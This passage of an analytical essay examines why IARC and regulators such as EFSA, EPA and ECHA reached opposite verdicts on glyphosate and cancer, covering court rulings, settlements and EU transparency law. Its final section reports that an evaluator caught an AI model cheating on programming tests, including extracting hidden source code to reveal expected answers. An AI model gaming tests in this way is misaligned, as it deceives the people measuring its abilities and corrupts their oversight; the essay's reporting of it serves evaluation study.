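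Portier's group also complained that outsiders could not check BfR's conclusions about DNA damage because those conclusions relied on confidential studies. EFSA replied that its published accounts were at least as detailed as the EPA and United Nations reports that IARC had used. That comparison is fair but does not fully answer the complaint, because IARC's panel had rejected some company data for lack of detail. The group also objected that BfR's report, unlike IARC's, named no authors and that most of the references were blacked out in the published version.

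They accused BfR of leaving out evidence of chromosome damage in exposed people. EFSA replied that those people had been exposed to commercial products and that IARC had not tried to separate the effects of glyphosate from those of the other ingredients. That objection was relevant to the EU's decision about the active substance, but weaker against IARC's verdict, which also covered the products.

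Portier's group objected that EFSA had first dismissed the tumours and then dismissed oxidative stress as a possible mechanism because there were no tumours. When the animal rating is in dispute, evidence about mechanisms could help show whether a borderline tumour increase is real, but EFSA did not make full use of it.

### EPA's outside panel and the Ninth Circuit

When EPA's staff presented their assessment to the Scientific Advisory Panel in December 2016, the panel's members disagreed on the descriptor. Some accepted "not likely to be carcinogenic to humans", while others preferred "suggestive evidence of carcinogenic potential". This disagreement is unsurprising because the examples in EPA's guidelines overlap. According to Midpage's *NRDC v. USEPA* (2022), a case summary on a legal research site, the panel and EPA's own research office both criticised the agency's methods and pointed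 to signals of NHL in the human studies.

EPA kept "not likely" in its revised paper of December 2017. The agency then relied on that paper in its 2020 interim decision, an intermediate step in the periodic review of glyphosate's registration, according to the National Agricultural Law Center's *Ninth Circuit Orders EPA to Revisit Conclusion*. Two groups of petitioners challenged the decision in the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court in San Francisco. The group led by the Rural Coalition challenged the conclusion on cancer, while the one led by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental organisation, mainly challenged the ecological assessment. The Ninth Circuit's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* (2022) lists Monsanto and ten farming and trade associations as intervenors.

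On 17 June 2022, the court found that "substantial evidence" did not support EPA's cancer conclusion, according to ELR's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* (2022), an entry in an environmental law reporter. Under the substantial-evidence test, judges check whether the agency's record could reasonably support its decision, so they did not have to decide whether glyphosate causes cancer. They struck down the human-health part of EPA's decision and sent it back to the agency.

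In *NRDC v. USEPA* (Justia, 2022), the court held that EPA's conclusion was in tension with parts of its own analysis and with the cancer guidelines it claimed to follow. EPA's "not likely" conclusion is hard to reconcile with its staff's uncertainty about non-Hodgkin lymphoma, and the agency had discounted trends that its guidelines would accept as statistically significant. The guidelines also warn assessors not to dismiss significant increases just because the rates fall within the range of historical controls.

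EPA did not concede that glyphosate posed a cancer risk. E&E News' *Court sends EPA back to work on glyphosate cancer finding* reported on the day of the ruling that the agency had said it found no evidence of such a risk, but that the Biden administration planned to revisit the issue. The ruling required EPA to reconsider its conclusion but did not specify which descriptor to use.

EPA's final step of combining the evidence probably did widen the split. If its staff had kept their doubts about the human studies and chosen "inadequate information", EPA's verdict would have been two rows below IARC's on the comparison of scales, instead of three. If they had chosen "suggestive evidence", as some of the outside panel preferred, the gap would have been one row. To reach IARC's row, EPA would have needed to accept an increase in animal tumours as real, or judge the human association plausible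 and supported by other experimental evidence.

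## Later reviews of the same evidence and how independent they were

Other bodies continued to assess glyphosate after 2015, and most of them agreed with EFSA and EPA. People who think IARC made a mistake often cite this agreement. A later review can be good evidence because new reviewers may catch errors that earlier ones missed, but it is much weaker evidence if they rely on the earlier reviewers' summaries of the studies.

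### The assessments of 2016 to 2023

| Assessment | Verdict on cancer | Animal studies used | Who prepared the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| JMPR, 2016 | Unlikely to pose a carcinogenic risk through the diet | Manufacturers' confidential reports and published studies | Experts chosen for the panel |
| Monsanto-funded panels, 2016 | The data do not support IARC's classification | Company studies and published studies | The panels' members |
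| ECHA, 2017 | No classification as a carcinogen | Company reports in the EU dossier and published studies | Germany |
| ECHA, 2022 | No classification as a carcinogen | An updated EU dossier | France, Hungary, the Netherlands and Sweden |
| EFSA, 2023 | Relied on ECHA's classification | The same dossier | The same four countries |

JMPR, the United Nations pesticide panel, gave a narrower answer than the others, covering only exposure through food. According to Lunn and colleagues, the manufacturers had submitted their confidential rodent studies to JMPR as well as to EPA and the EU agencies.

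The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) runs the procedure that sets a chemical's official hazard class under the CLP Regulation. In this procedure, its Committee for Risk Assessment, whose members are nominated by EU countries, judges only hazard, not risk. In March 2017 the committee concluded that glyphosate did not meet the criteria for a carcinogen. It was considering a proposal from Germany, which had also drafted the assessment behind EFSA's 2015 conclusion. The committee rejected parts of the proposal, such as a warning about organ damage from repeated exposure.

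Four countries replaced Germany for the next renewal, and the manufacturers again supplied the dossier. ECHA's committee used the four countries' draft when it reached the same conclusion on cancer in May 2022, and EFSA used it for its July 2023 review. EFSA found no "critical area of concern", its term for a problem that affects every proposed use, but it listed gaps in the data, including one on the toxicity of an ingredient in the product under review. It did not judge the cancer question afresh, because it started from ECHA's classification. Lunn and colleagues sensibly list ECHA and EFSA as a single source on the animal studies.

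### The four panels that Monsanto paid for

The experts Intertek convened for Monsanto worked in four panels, covering exposure, studies of people, animal studies and DNA damage. They rejected IARC's classification, found no support for a causal link between glyphosate and non-Hodgkin lymphoma, considered the data on multiple myeloma too sparse to judge, and concluded that glyphosate does not pose a genotoxic hazard.

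Several panel members had helped write the literature they were reviewing. Helmut Greim, who had led the 2015 review of company rodent studies, sat on the animal panel. Larry Kier and David Kirkland, who had summarised the company tests for DNA damage, sat on the genotoxicity panel. The epidemiology panel included Tom Sorahan, who had re-analysed the Agricultural Health Study's myeloma data, and John Acquavella, who had retired from Monsanto. IARC had declined to rely on the rodent review or the DNA-damage summary, and the panels gave the people who produced them another opportunity to endorse them.

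The panels also said that IARC had contradicted a consensus of earlier reviews. They cited seven, by Canada's health department, the WHO, the European Commission, EPA (twice), Kier and Kirkland, and Williams, Kroes and Munro. The last is the 2000 review that a journal has since retracted. Food Safety Magazine reports that the retraction also raised the possibility that the company had made undisclosed payments to Williams, Kroes and Munro. Gary Williams, the review's lead author, also led the panels' overview paper. Two of the seven supposedly separate reviews, this one and Kier and Kirkland's, were the work of people on the panels.

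The argument over the retraction involves some of the same people. *Retraction of the Landmark Glyphosate Safety Publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro* (Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues, 2026) called for the journal to reverse its decision, and its many signatories included Colin Berry, who had served on the animal panel.

The panels' arguments could still be right, and readers can check many of them against the tumour counts. But the panels' disagreement with IARC is, by itself, almost no evidence that IARC was wrong, because Monsanto paid for the panels and much of the evidence they judged came from the company or from their own members.

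### Counting the verdicts

In *EPA Concludes Glyphosate Is Not Likely to Be Carcinogenic to Humans*, a North Carolina State University page, Maxwell and Gannon write that EPA's finding matches that of nearly every major regulatory body, naming Canada, Europe, Germany and the United Nations. But Germany drafted Europe's assessment, so those two count as one finding, and the United Nations finding is JMPR's, which covers only exposure through food.

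Epidemiologists deal with the same problem when several papers describe the same people. Quraishi, Arroyave and colleagues (2026), in *Glyphosate and Glyphosate-Based Herbicides Cancer Hazard Assessment Protocol Human Cancer Studies*, found eight publications on glyphosate and blood cancers from cohort studies. Six came from the Agricultural Health Study, and the other two came from AGRICOH, which also includes that study's farmers. Quraishi and colleagues counted the eight as two study populations and used the largest pooled analysis or the longest follow-up as the main source for each.

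A calculation with invented numbers shows how much difference such overlap can make. Suppose each assessor classifies a chemical correctly 80% of the time, whether or not it causes cancer. A verdict of "not a carcinogen" is then four times as likely for a harmless chemical as for a carcinogen (0.8 ÷ 0.2). If six assessors work independently and all give that verdict, the ratio is 4⁶, or 4,096. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the studies or methods they share would lead all of them to say "not a carcinogen" whatever the truth:

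- chance of six such verdicts for a harmless chemical = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8⁶ = 0.336
- chance of six such verdicts for a carcinogen = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2⁶ = 0.100
- ratio = 0.336 ÷ 0.100 = about 3.4

Under the same assumption, a single verdict has a ratio of 2.9, so the other five add very little. Even a thousand unanimous verdicts from near-perfect assessors could not raise the ratio above 10.

How much the later glyphosate verdicts add depends on where an error might be. If a laboratory missed tumours or used too few animals, rereading its report will not usually reveal the problem. IARC's review has the same weakness, because most of the rodent studies it counted also came from manufacturers.

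Errors of interpretation are easier for a new reviewer to find. The charge that BfR copied from the applicants weakens the 2022 verdict much less, because four other countries drafted that assessment and ECHA's committee then examined it. Portier's reanalysis had been in print for two years, so the reviewers could read the strongest version of the opposing case. Their agreement with Germany is evidence that Germany had not overlooked something obvious.

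But ECHA had to apply the EU's criteria, so it could not test whether they were sound. Its committee used the same legal definition of a carcinogen and the same list of considerations for judging tumours in both 2017 and 2022. If that list leads assessors to discount real effects that appear in only one sex or one study, it would have done so both times.

JMPR's verdict is more informative because the panel worked outside EU law and did not simply repeat EFSA's conclusion. Its doubts about whether very high doses cause cancer in mice suggest that it weighed the tumour evidence itself. The official reviewers therefore agree most firmly that people are unlikely to get cancer from glyphosate in food, a modest conclusion that IARC's classification does not contradict.

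On whether glyphosate is a cancer hazard, the EU counts as one verdict against IARC's and EPA as another, though a court has struck down EPA's. Reviews by Canada and other countries add some weight, but they too rely on tests that manufacturers submit. IARC's supporters also overlap with its panel, nine of whose members signed Portier's 2016 commentary, so the commentary is not a new assessment by 90 scientists.

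The argument from numbers also leaves out bodies that do not license pesticides. In 2021 Inserm, France's national institute for health research, reported a "moderate presumption" of a link between glyphosate and NHL. It had reviewed the scientific literature on pesticides and health, emphasizing studies of people, rather than assessing a manufacturer's dossier. Regulators and research institutes may therefore disagree partly because they start from different evidence, and counting more regulators would not remove that difference.

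### A federal review without a rating

In late 2025 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) asked scientists at the National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences (NIEHS) to review whether glyphosate is linked to cancer or harms male fertility, according to NIEHS. NIEHS is part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which belongs to HHS. NIEHS researchers wrote one protocol for reviewing animal studies, dated 18 March 2026, and another for human studies, dated 6 April. A protocol sets out how researchers will find and judge studies before they draw conclusions, which makes it harder to adjust the methods to suit a result.

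The team planned to use the criteria of the Report on Carcinogens, the US government's official list of cancer hazards. The team would have rated the human and animal evidence separately, without combining the ratings into an overall verdict or reviewing mechanistic studies. One stated purpose was to address the disagreement between IARC, EPA and ECHA.

The team then dropped the ratings. NIEHS's *Protocol Development* says that the researchers were now preparing journal papers that would discuss the evidence and its gaps, and that they would not use the steps for reaching "level-of-evidence conclusions". It gives no reason for the change. IARC and the regulators had disagreed mainly about how to rate the animal evidence, so the team's ratings would have been the easiest part of its work to compare with their conclusions.

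The NIEHS review was partly independent of the earlier ones. NIEHS did not work from an applicant's draft, and it planned to judge each study's biases and sensitivity itself. But for the unpublished rodent studies it relied on secondary sources, including regulators' summaries, the Greim tables and Portier's reanalysis. NIEHS also has ties to evidence on both sides. Portier spent most of his career there, and the institute helps run the Agricultural Health Study, the largest single source of evidence against a link with NHL.

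The request came from a department headed by Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who has long said that glyphosate causes cancer. That is a reason to read the results carefully, but the researchers' caveats do not seem intended to please him.

### The November preprints

The researchers posted three papers online in the third week of November 2026. All were preprints, so no journal had yet peer-reviewed them. One covered studies of people, another covered animal experiments, and the third was an overview.

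The human review reported a positive association between glyphosate herbicides and cancers of the blood and lymphatic system. The Defender's *NIH Researchers Link Glyphosate to Non-Hodgkin Lymphoma, Leukemia* reports that the researchers thought bias was unlikely to explain the association but could not rule it out. The Defender belongs to Children's Health Defense, an advocacy group that Kennedy used to lead. In his newsletter, the epidemiologist Gideon Meyerowitz-Katz quotes a longer passage from the review, in which the researchers add that the types of non-Hodgkin lymphoma differed from study to study and that chance "cannot be reasonably ruled out" (Health Nerd (2026), in *Glyphosate Still Probably Doesn’t Cause Cancer*).

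The animal review covered six experiments in mice and nine in rats, according to Truthout's *New Research Bolsters Evidence That Glyphosate Herbicide Can Cause Cancer*. It concluded that glyphosate or its products were associated with cancer in rodents, with tumours in several organs, including lymphomas and kidney tumours in mice and leukaemia in rats. The EU had accepted only four mouse studies in 2015, so some of the difference may come from which experiments the reviewers counted.

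The claim that this was new evidence depends mostly on the rat leukaemia finding, which in turn depends on the Ramazzini Institute's 2025 experiment. The diagnoses in that experiment are disputed, and EPA and ECHA had reached their verdicts before it appeared. For the mouse tumours, the NIEHS team judged experiments that other reviewers had been arguing over for years.

The overview concluded that glyphosate "may be a human carcinogen", but that the effects were mostly small and not consistently repeated. It added that even a small increase in risk could cause many cancers because exposure is widespread. The human studies do not establish such an increase for the general public, because they mostly cover people who worked with glyphosate products.

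### Reading the preprints both ways

Center for Biological Diversity's *Three New NIH Studies Link Glyphosate to Cancer* (2026), a press release from an American conservation group, claimed that the findings mirrored IARC's. Cynthia Curl, a public health professor at Boise State University, went further in a Washington Post report reprinted as Inland News Today's *Federal scientists flag new cancer concerns with common herbicide* (2026), saying that the papers essentially showed "sufficient carcinogenicity in animals and probable evidence in humans". Her wording resembles an official rating, which the NIEHS team had decided not to give.

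Meyerowitz-Katz argued almost the opposite, that the reviews basically agreed with EPA and the European agencies. He is right that the reviews contain no new experiments and that the human evidence is weak. By his account, the two of six NHL sources that NIEHS rated as high quality, the Agricultural Health Study and the international lymphoma consortium, found no overall association. But "may be a human carcinogen" leaves some basis for concern, which EPA's "not likely" descriptor rules out.

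He also treated the researchers' statement about chance as an admission that the link could be a fluke. It could be, but IARC's "limited" rating also allows for that possibility. Without a rating for the animal studies, readers cannot tell whether the NIEHS findings would lead to Group 2A or 2B under IARC's rules. The references to several organs and both species suggest "sufficient" animal evidence, but the lack of consistent repetition weighs against that rating.

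The Center for Biological Diversity claimed that scientists outside EPA never review the agency's cancer findings before it finalises them, but EPA had taken its glyphosate assessment to an outside panel in 2016. The group also said that NIEHS had linked glyphosate to cellular pathways that can cause cancer. The protocols had excluded mechanistic studies, so the planned search behind the tumour findings did not cover the evidence for this link.

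Meyerowitz-Katz weakened his own case with a miscalculation. He wrote that a 75 kg adult would have to eat 37.5 kg of rice a day at EPA's residue limit to match the top dose in the Ramazzini study, 50 mg/kg. The limit is 0.1 mg/kg, so the correct figure is 37.5 tonnes. He also called the 50 mg/kg dose extremely high. It is about 17,000 times the European estimate of dietary intake, but low for a rodent cancer study.

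The Defender stressed that every human study reported at least one positive association with a blood or lymphatic cancer. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because if a study tests a harmless chemical against ten types of cancer, about half of the relative risks should be above 1.0 by chance, and the probability that at least one will be is 99.9%. The probability of at least one statistically significant increase is about 22%. These probabilities assume that the ten results are independent, which is only roughly true. An association with the same type of lymphoma in study after study would be much harder to dismiss, but the NIEHS researchers said they had not found one.

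Bayer bought Monsanto in 2018. According to The Defender, Bayer's US subsidiary Ruveon said that it was examining the reviews, that they had not been independently peer reviewed, and that people had used glyphosate safely for 50 years.

### EPA's reassessment

EPA has been reassessing whether glyphosate causes cancer since the Ninth Circuit's ruling in 2022. On 25 August 2026, it published a list of the studies it had found, including some published since its last open literature search in 2017. It described how it would screen them and invited comments. At the time, it expected to finish the new risk assessment in late 2026.

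In September EPA and HHS signed an agreement to share research on glyphosate, which officials described as an expansion of the review (Gillam, 2026, *EPA and HHS Teaming Up on Expanded Review of Glyphosate Weedkiller Safety*). The expected date then slipped to early 2027, according to the Polish news report *Niepokojące ustalenia w sprawie glifosatu. Znaleźli związek z rakiem krwi* (GeekWeek). The comment period closed on 23 November, days after the preprints appeared, so outside scientists had little time to address them.

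EPA says it will screen the NIEHS reviews by the same criteria as other published work and explain how any that qualify affect its conclusions. The new assessment will also cover genetic damage, reproduction and child development, and will consider exposure through food, consumer products and work. The joint working group has told EPA that more research would help on topics including the toxicity of formulations and surfactants and the health of people who use pesticides at work. EPA's 2016 paper concentrated on the active ingredient, so examining formulations thoroughly would bring the agency's question closer to IARC's.

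The two agencies will not decide together, because federal law leaves the decision on glyphosate to EPA. Both answer to a president who signed an order in February 2026 promoting glyphosate production as a matter of national security. EPA had not published the new assessment by late November. It plans to take public comments on the first version, which will not be final.

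## What the opposite verdicts did in licensing, labelling and the courts

Governments and courts had to act on glyphosate while the scientists still disagreed. California added it to an official list of carcinogens because of IARC's verdict, while the EU renewed its approval based on EFSA's and ECHA's assessments. In American trials, cancer patients could cite IARC and Monsanto could cite EPA.

### California's blocked warning

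Proposition 65, a California law from 1986, requires businesses to warn people before exposing them to chemicals on a state list of known causes of cancer or reproductive harm. A provision tied to the state's Labor Code requires the Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment (OEHHA) to list substances that IARC has found to be carcinogenic. OEHHA's notice *Glyphosate Listed Effective July 7, 2017* (2017) added glyphosate under this provision after Monsanto failed to stop the listing in a trial court. The office had earlier found glyphosate unlikely to cause cancer, according to Sidley's *Regulatory Litigation Update* (2023), a law firm's note to clients, but the provision still required it to list the chemical.

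Proposition 65 takes account of exposure. Businesses need not warn about exposures below a "no significant risk level", which California sets at one extra cancer per 100,000 people exposed for life. For glyphosate, OEHHA put the level at 1,100 micrograms a day. The average American swallows about 5 micrograms a day, according to the urine-sample estimate given earlier, and the much higher European dietary estimate is about 210. Most food would therefore have needed no warning, but a company that wrongly left one off risked penalties of up to $2,500 per violation per day.

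Wheat growers and other businesses sued, arguing that the warning violated their constitutional right not to express a view they rejected. A federal judge blocked the requirement in February 2018 and made the order permanent in June 2020. On 7 November 2023 the Ninth Circuit upheld the permanent order by two votes to one, as ELR's *National Ass'n of Wheat Growers v. Bonta* (2023) records. A state can fairly easily require businesses to print information that is "purely factual and uncontroversial". For any other warning, it must show that the requirement directly advances a substantial public interest and is no more extensive than necessary.

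California had tried to meet the objection by drafting a warning that reported both verdicts. The National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Finds Glyphosate Prop 65 Warning Unconstitutional* reproduces the text, which said that IARC had classified glyphosate as probably carcinogenic, that EPA had found it not likely to be, and that other authorities agreed with EPA. The warning also said that a buyer's "potential risk" depended on the level and duration of exposure. The judges still found it misleading. They reasoned that an ordinary reader would conclude from it that glyphosate was risky, when IARC had identified a hazard and no agency had found a risk.

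The majority understood the agencies' positions better than many news reports had, because it recognised that the regulators had rejected claims of a hazard as well as of a risk. Its distinction between hazard and risk was less helpful for judging the human evidence, because the farmers in the lymphoma studies had used glyphosate products in the normal way. The court's other objection, that the science was unresolved, would be harder to overcome by redrafting the warning, because any accurate version would have to mention the dispute that made it controversial.

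Glyphosate is still on California's list. The state can explain its view on its own website or in advertisements, as the judges suggested, but it cannot make sellers print the warning.

### What the juries had to decide

Lawsuits by people with NHL posed a different question from the one any agency had answered. A plaintiff in a civil case generally has to show that the product more likely than not caused his or her own illness. A relative risk gives a rough idea of how hard that is. If the association is entirely causal, the share of cases among exposed people that would not otherwise have occurred is:

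- share due to exposure = (relative risk − 1) ÷ relative risk
- at 1.3, IARC's pooled estimate: 0.3 ÷ 1.3 = 23%
- at 1.73, for more than two days' use a year in the North American project: 0.73 ÷ 1.73 = 42%
- at 2.1, from the 2003 American case-control analysis: 1.1 ÷ 2.1 = 52%

The share of cancers among exposed people that is attributable to the exposure exceeds one half only when the relative risk exceeds 2, and most pooled estimates for glyphosate are well below 2. A patient can still argue that unusually heavy use, or the absence of other risk factors, makes their case different from the average. But someone could accept IARC's verdict and still doubt that glyphosate caused a particular person's lymphoma.

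In 2019 a jury in the first federal trial found for Edwin Hardeman, a Californian with non-Hodgkin lymphoma, and awarded him $75 million in punitive damages, according to Courthouse News' *Roundup settlement of up to $45 million wins final approval*. The judge later cut the total award to about $25 million. Punitive damages punish a company's conduct, so their size is a poor guide to the strength of the cancer evidence.

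Monsanto argued that the Hardeman case should never have reached a jury, because EPA had approved Roundup's label without a cancer warning. The Ninth Circuit rejected that argument in 2021, but in 2023 it barred California from requiring a cancer warning. The rulings are compatible, since the first concerned whether federal pesticide law overrode state law and the second concerned free speech. Even so, a jury could penalise companies for omitting a warning that the state could not require.

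The US government changed sides twice during the dispute. It first supported Monsanto against Hardeman. After a change of administration, it told the Supreme Court that federal law did not prevent states from requiring warnings about long-term dangers such as cancer. Capital Press' *Supreme Court won't review lawsuit over pesticide cancer risk labeling* reports that the justices declined to hear the company's appeal in June 2022. The government later returned to the company's side under the Trump administration.

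### Monsanto v. Durnell

By 2024 the federal appeals courts were divided over whether people could sue over the lack of a cancer warning on Roundup. The law firm Dechert lists rulings from the Ninth and Eleventh Circuits that allowed these failure-to-warn claims and one from the Third Circuit that blocked them. The Supreme Court resolved the conflict in a case brought by John Durnell, a Missouri man who had used Roundup for about 20 years and developed non-Hodgkin lymphoma. A state jury had awarded him $1.25 million because Monsanto had not put a cancer warning on the label.

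The justices had to decide whether FIFRA, the federal pesticide law, overrides, or preempts, such a claim. The act forbids states to impose labelling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. On 25 June 2026 the Court ruled for Monsanto by seven votes to two. Hjelmaas, in *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*, sets out the reasoning in Justice Brett Kavanaugh's majority opinion:

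1. A duty that a state court enforces through damages counts as a labelling requirement, as the Court had already held in 2005.
2. A manufacturer must use the label that EPA has approved and may not change it without the agency's permission. The approved label is therefore itself a federal requirement.
3. EPA approved Roundup's label without a cancer warning, so a state claim that demands one adds to the federal requirement, and FIFRA bars it.

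Durnell had replied that Missouri law and FIFRA required the same thing, an adequate warning. The majority thought this too general because it left out EPA's detailed decisions about what each label must contain. Durnell also relied on a clause under which registering a pesticide is no defence to an offence under FIFRA. The majority read the clause as preserving EPA's power to enforce the law, with no bearing on private claims in state courts.

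In dissent, Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, instead found the federal requirement in FIFRA's ban on "misbranding". The ban covers selling a pesticide without the warnings needed to protect health, and it still applies after EPA has approved a label. In her view, a state claim enforcing an equivalent duty adds nothing to federal law. According to IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk, she also warned that manufacturers would have less reason to seek new warnings as evidence emerged. The majority answered that companies must report new safety information, EPA can act on it, and citizens can petition the agency.

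The disagreement matters because the science can change faster than a label. EPA reviewers called glyphosate a possible human carcinogen in 1985, and the Ninth Circuit rejected the agency's latest cancer reasoning in 2022, although Hjelmaas writes that EPA has consistently found glyphosate unlikely to cause cancer since 1974. The Supreme Court decided whose judgement controls the label, and did not need to decide whether EPA was right about cancer.

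The ruling applies at least where EPA has evaluated the risk in question, according to the National Law Review's *SCOTUS*, so it may not cover dangers the agency has never examined. It also concerns only warnings, so patients can still claim that a product was defectively designed or that a company committed fraud. Such claims may be harder to win. In the first Roundup trial after the ruling, the jury unanimously found for Monsanto on design, fraud and negligence, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *Court Approves Second Roundup® (Glyphosate) Settlement* (2026), a commentary by a law firm. The jury decided only that these plaintiffs had not proved their case, though Bayer took the result as support for the regulators' view of glyphosate.

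Durnell makes EPA's pending reassessment more important. Before June 2026, a patient could ask a jury to prefer IARC's conclusion to EPA's when deciding what a label should have said. Now a cancer warning on Roundup depends on EPA or a change in the law.

### Paying claims without settling the science

In 2020 Bayer agreed to pay up to $10.9 billion to settle about 100,000 Roundup claims. The federal judge who had presided over Hardeman's trial refused to approve a further $2 billion plan for people who had used Roundup but might not fall ill until later. Bayer then removed glyphosate from its American lawn and garden products but kept selling it to farmers. The lawsuits led to this change, which no regulator had required and IARC's verdict alone had not brought about.

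In a separate class action, Bayer agreed to pay up to $45 million to buyers who said they had overpaid for Roundup because it carried no cancer warning. These buyers did not allege illness and could claim between $0.50 and $33 a bottle.

On 4 March 2026, a Missouri state court gave preliminary approval to a nationwide class settlement that also covered future claims, according to Bayer's *Missouri court grants preliminary approval of Roundup™ class settlement* (2026). The Supreme Court did not rule until almost four months later, so both sides negotiated without knowing who would win. After the ruling, some people who had left the settlement to pursue their own claims asked to rejoin it, and the court postponed the final hearing to September so that administrators could process their requests, according to Bayer's *Roundup™ Litigation* (2026).

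On 20 November 2026, Judge Timothy Boyer gave final approval to a settlement under which Bayer will pay up to $7.25 billion over two decades. ConsumerAffairs' *Judge approves $7.25 billion Roundup settlement* reports that the deal covers people exposed to Roundup before 17 February 2026 who already have non-Hodgkin lymphoma (NHL) or are diagnosed with it within 16 years after the deal takes effect. Average payments range from about $10,000 to $165,000, depending on exposure, age at diagnosis and severity of disease. An appeal would suspend further payments.

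Bayer did not admit liability, and the payment scale does not depend on proof that Roundup caused each person's lymphoma. The settlement protects the company from claims that survive Durnell and lets patients receive compensation without the risk of losing at trial. Bill Billings, an Iowan who had used Roundup almost daily in the warmer months for two decades, told Iowa Public Radio that he didn't see the settlement as a win for people with the disease (*A judge approves Bayer's $7 billion nationwide Roundup settlement*, 2026). The sum reflects the cost and uncertainty of litigation, so it is not evidence either way about whether glyphosate causes cancer.

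### Two European renewals

ECHA's March 2017 opinion removed the possibility of a category 1B listing, the main legal obstacle to renewing glyphosate in the EU. National governments then had to vote on the Commission's proposal to renew. A qualified majority requires 55% of member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population.

In 2016 the Commission first proposed a renewal of up to 15 years, but it could not get enough votes and eventually offered five. On 9 November 2017 the five-year proposal also failed to win a qualified majority, with 14 countries in favour, 9 against and 5 abstaining. It passed in an appeal committee on 27 November, after Germany switched from abstention to support. The 18 countries in favour represented just over 65% of the EU's population, a narrow qualified majority.

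In 2023 EU member states voted twice on renewing glyphosate's approval, and neither vote produced a qualified majority for or against. Germany and France were among the countries that abstained. EU rules allow the Commission to adopt its proposal when an appeal committee reaches no decision, and it renewed the approval for ten years, until 15 December 2033. Governments that abstained could therefore avoid endorsing the herbicide without having to stop its use.

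IARC's verdict had no direct legal force in these votes, but it probably made support harder to win. EFSA's findings on cancer gave no reason to cut the renewal period from 15 years to five. The EU also acted on some of the concerns about formulations by banning the surfactant POEA, a suspect ingredient, from glyphosate products in 2016. The 2023 renewal reduced exposure by prohibiting spraying crops to dry them before harvest. The EU could take both measures without deciding which cancer classification was right.

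### Opening the company studies

Campaigners had more success in getting access to the evidence. Four Green members of the European Parliament asked EFSA for the methods and results of unpublished cancer studies on glyphosate, and another applicant, Anthony Tweedale, asked for two studies used to set glyphosate's safe daily intake. EFSA withheld material to protect the manufacturers' commercial interests. On 7 March 2019 the EU's General Court annulled both refusals.

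The court relied on a rule that the public interest in information about emissions into the environment overrides commercial interests. EFSA had argued that toxicity studies were not about emissions. The judges replied that people need to know how a substance released into the environment could affect them, as well as how much is released. The decisions gave outsiders better grounds for obtaining full laboratory reports, which Portier needed for his reanalysis. But outsiders still had to know which studies to ask for, and might receive them only after the assessment was over.

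More than a million people signed a European Citizens' Initiative, a formal petition that obliges the European Commission to reply. It called for a ban on glyphosate, EU-wide targets for reducing pesticide use, and approval decisions based only on published studies commissioned by public authorities. In December 2017 the Commission refused to ban glyphosate or set targets. It also kept the rule that manufacturers must pay for safety studies, arguing that taxpayers should not bear the cost, but promised a law on transparency.

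The result was Regulation 2019/1381, which took effect on 27 March 2021. Under this law:

- EFSA publishes the studies supporting an application early in the assessment, except for details that qualify as confidential.
- Companies and laboratories must notify EFSA of studies before they start, so a company cannot quietly leave out an unwelcome result.
- EFSA consults the public on whether other relevant data exist.
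- The Commission can ask EFSA to commission its own studies in exceptional cases of serious controversy or conflicting results.

These provisions solve much of the access problem. Outside scientists can check tumour counts while an assessment is still open, and a future IARC panel would be less likely to have only a summary like the one the earlier panel rejected in the Greim review. The register also addresses selective reporting, which publishing the submitted studies would not reveal. But glyphosate's latest renewal application predated the new rules, so they have not yet applied to a full review of the chemical.

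The law does not specify how assessors should interpret the evidence. IARC and the EU disagreed about eight rodent studies that both had counted, and more disclosure would not have settled whether to trust a trend test or how to use historical controls. Manufacturers also still choose the laboratories and pay for most of the tests. The power to order independent studies could help, but only if the Commission uses it.

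### The duty to explain a disagreement

Article 30 of Regulation 178/2002, the EU law that created EFSA, already required the authority to watch for possible conflicts between its scientific opinions and those of bodies doing similar work. When it found one, it had to contact the other body, make sure they shared all relevant information, and identify the points in dispute.

A stronger duty applies if the other body is an EU agency, one of the Commission's scientific committees or a member state's own authority. The two must cooperate either to resolve a substantive disagreement or to publish a joint document that clarifies the contested issues and the uncertainties in the data.

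IARC is part of the World Health Organization, so the stronger duty does not cover it, and an EU regulation could not have compelled it to take part anyway. EFSA could publish its own account of the differences, but it could not require IARC to agree on a list of disputed points or sign a joint explanation, so each body gave a separate account.

A joint document might have shown much earlier that the main dispute was over how to interpret the same rodent tumours. Article 30 guarantees such a document only between bodies that often share a legal framework and, as EFSA and ECHA did for glyphosate, use the same dossier. Regulation 2019/1381 did not extend this guarantee to other bodies.

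## AI evidence that already supports opposite readings

The disagreement over glyphosate had five sources: how to score a result, what to test, which evidence to trust, what question to answer and who can see the data. Recent tests of AI systems offer a parallel to each. Most of these tests are capability evaluations, which measure what a system can do but not necessarily what harm its use will cause. AI developers run many of them on their own models, while nonprofits and a few government institutes run others.

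### How to score a model that cheats

Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit, rates AI models by the length of the programming tasks they can complete. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that this horizon grew from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

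In June 2026, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a new OpenAI model, and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had run with the same software (METR, 2026). By METR's definition, a model cheats if it exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Sol's measured time horizon depended on how METR scored such cases.

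| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | – |

An earlier model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. The Decoder pointed out that Sol ranks below Mythos Preview under the standard method but far above it if the cheating counts as success.

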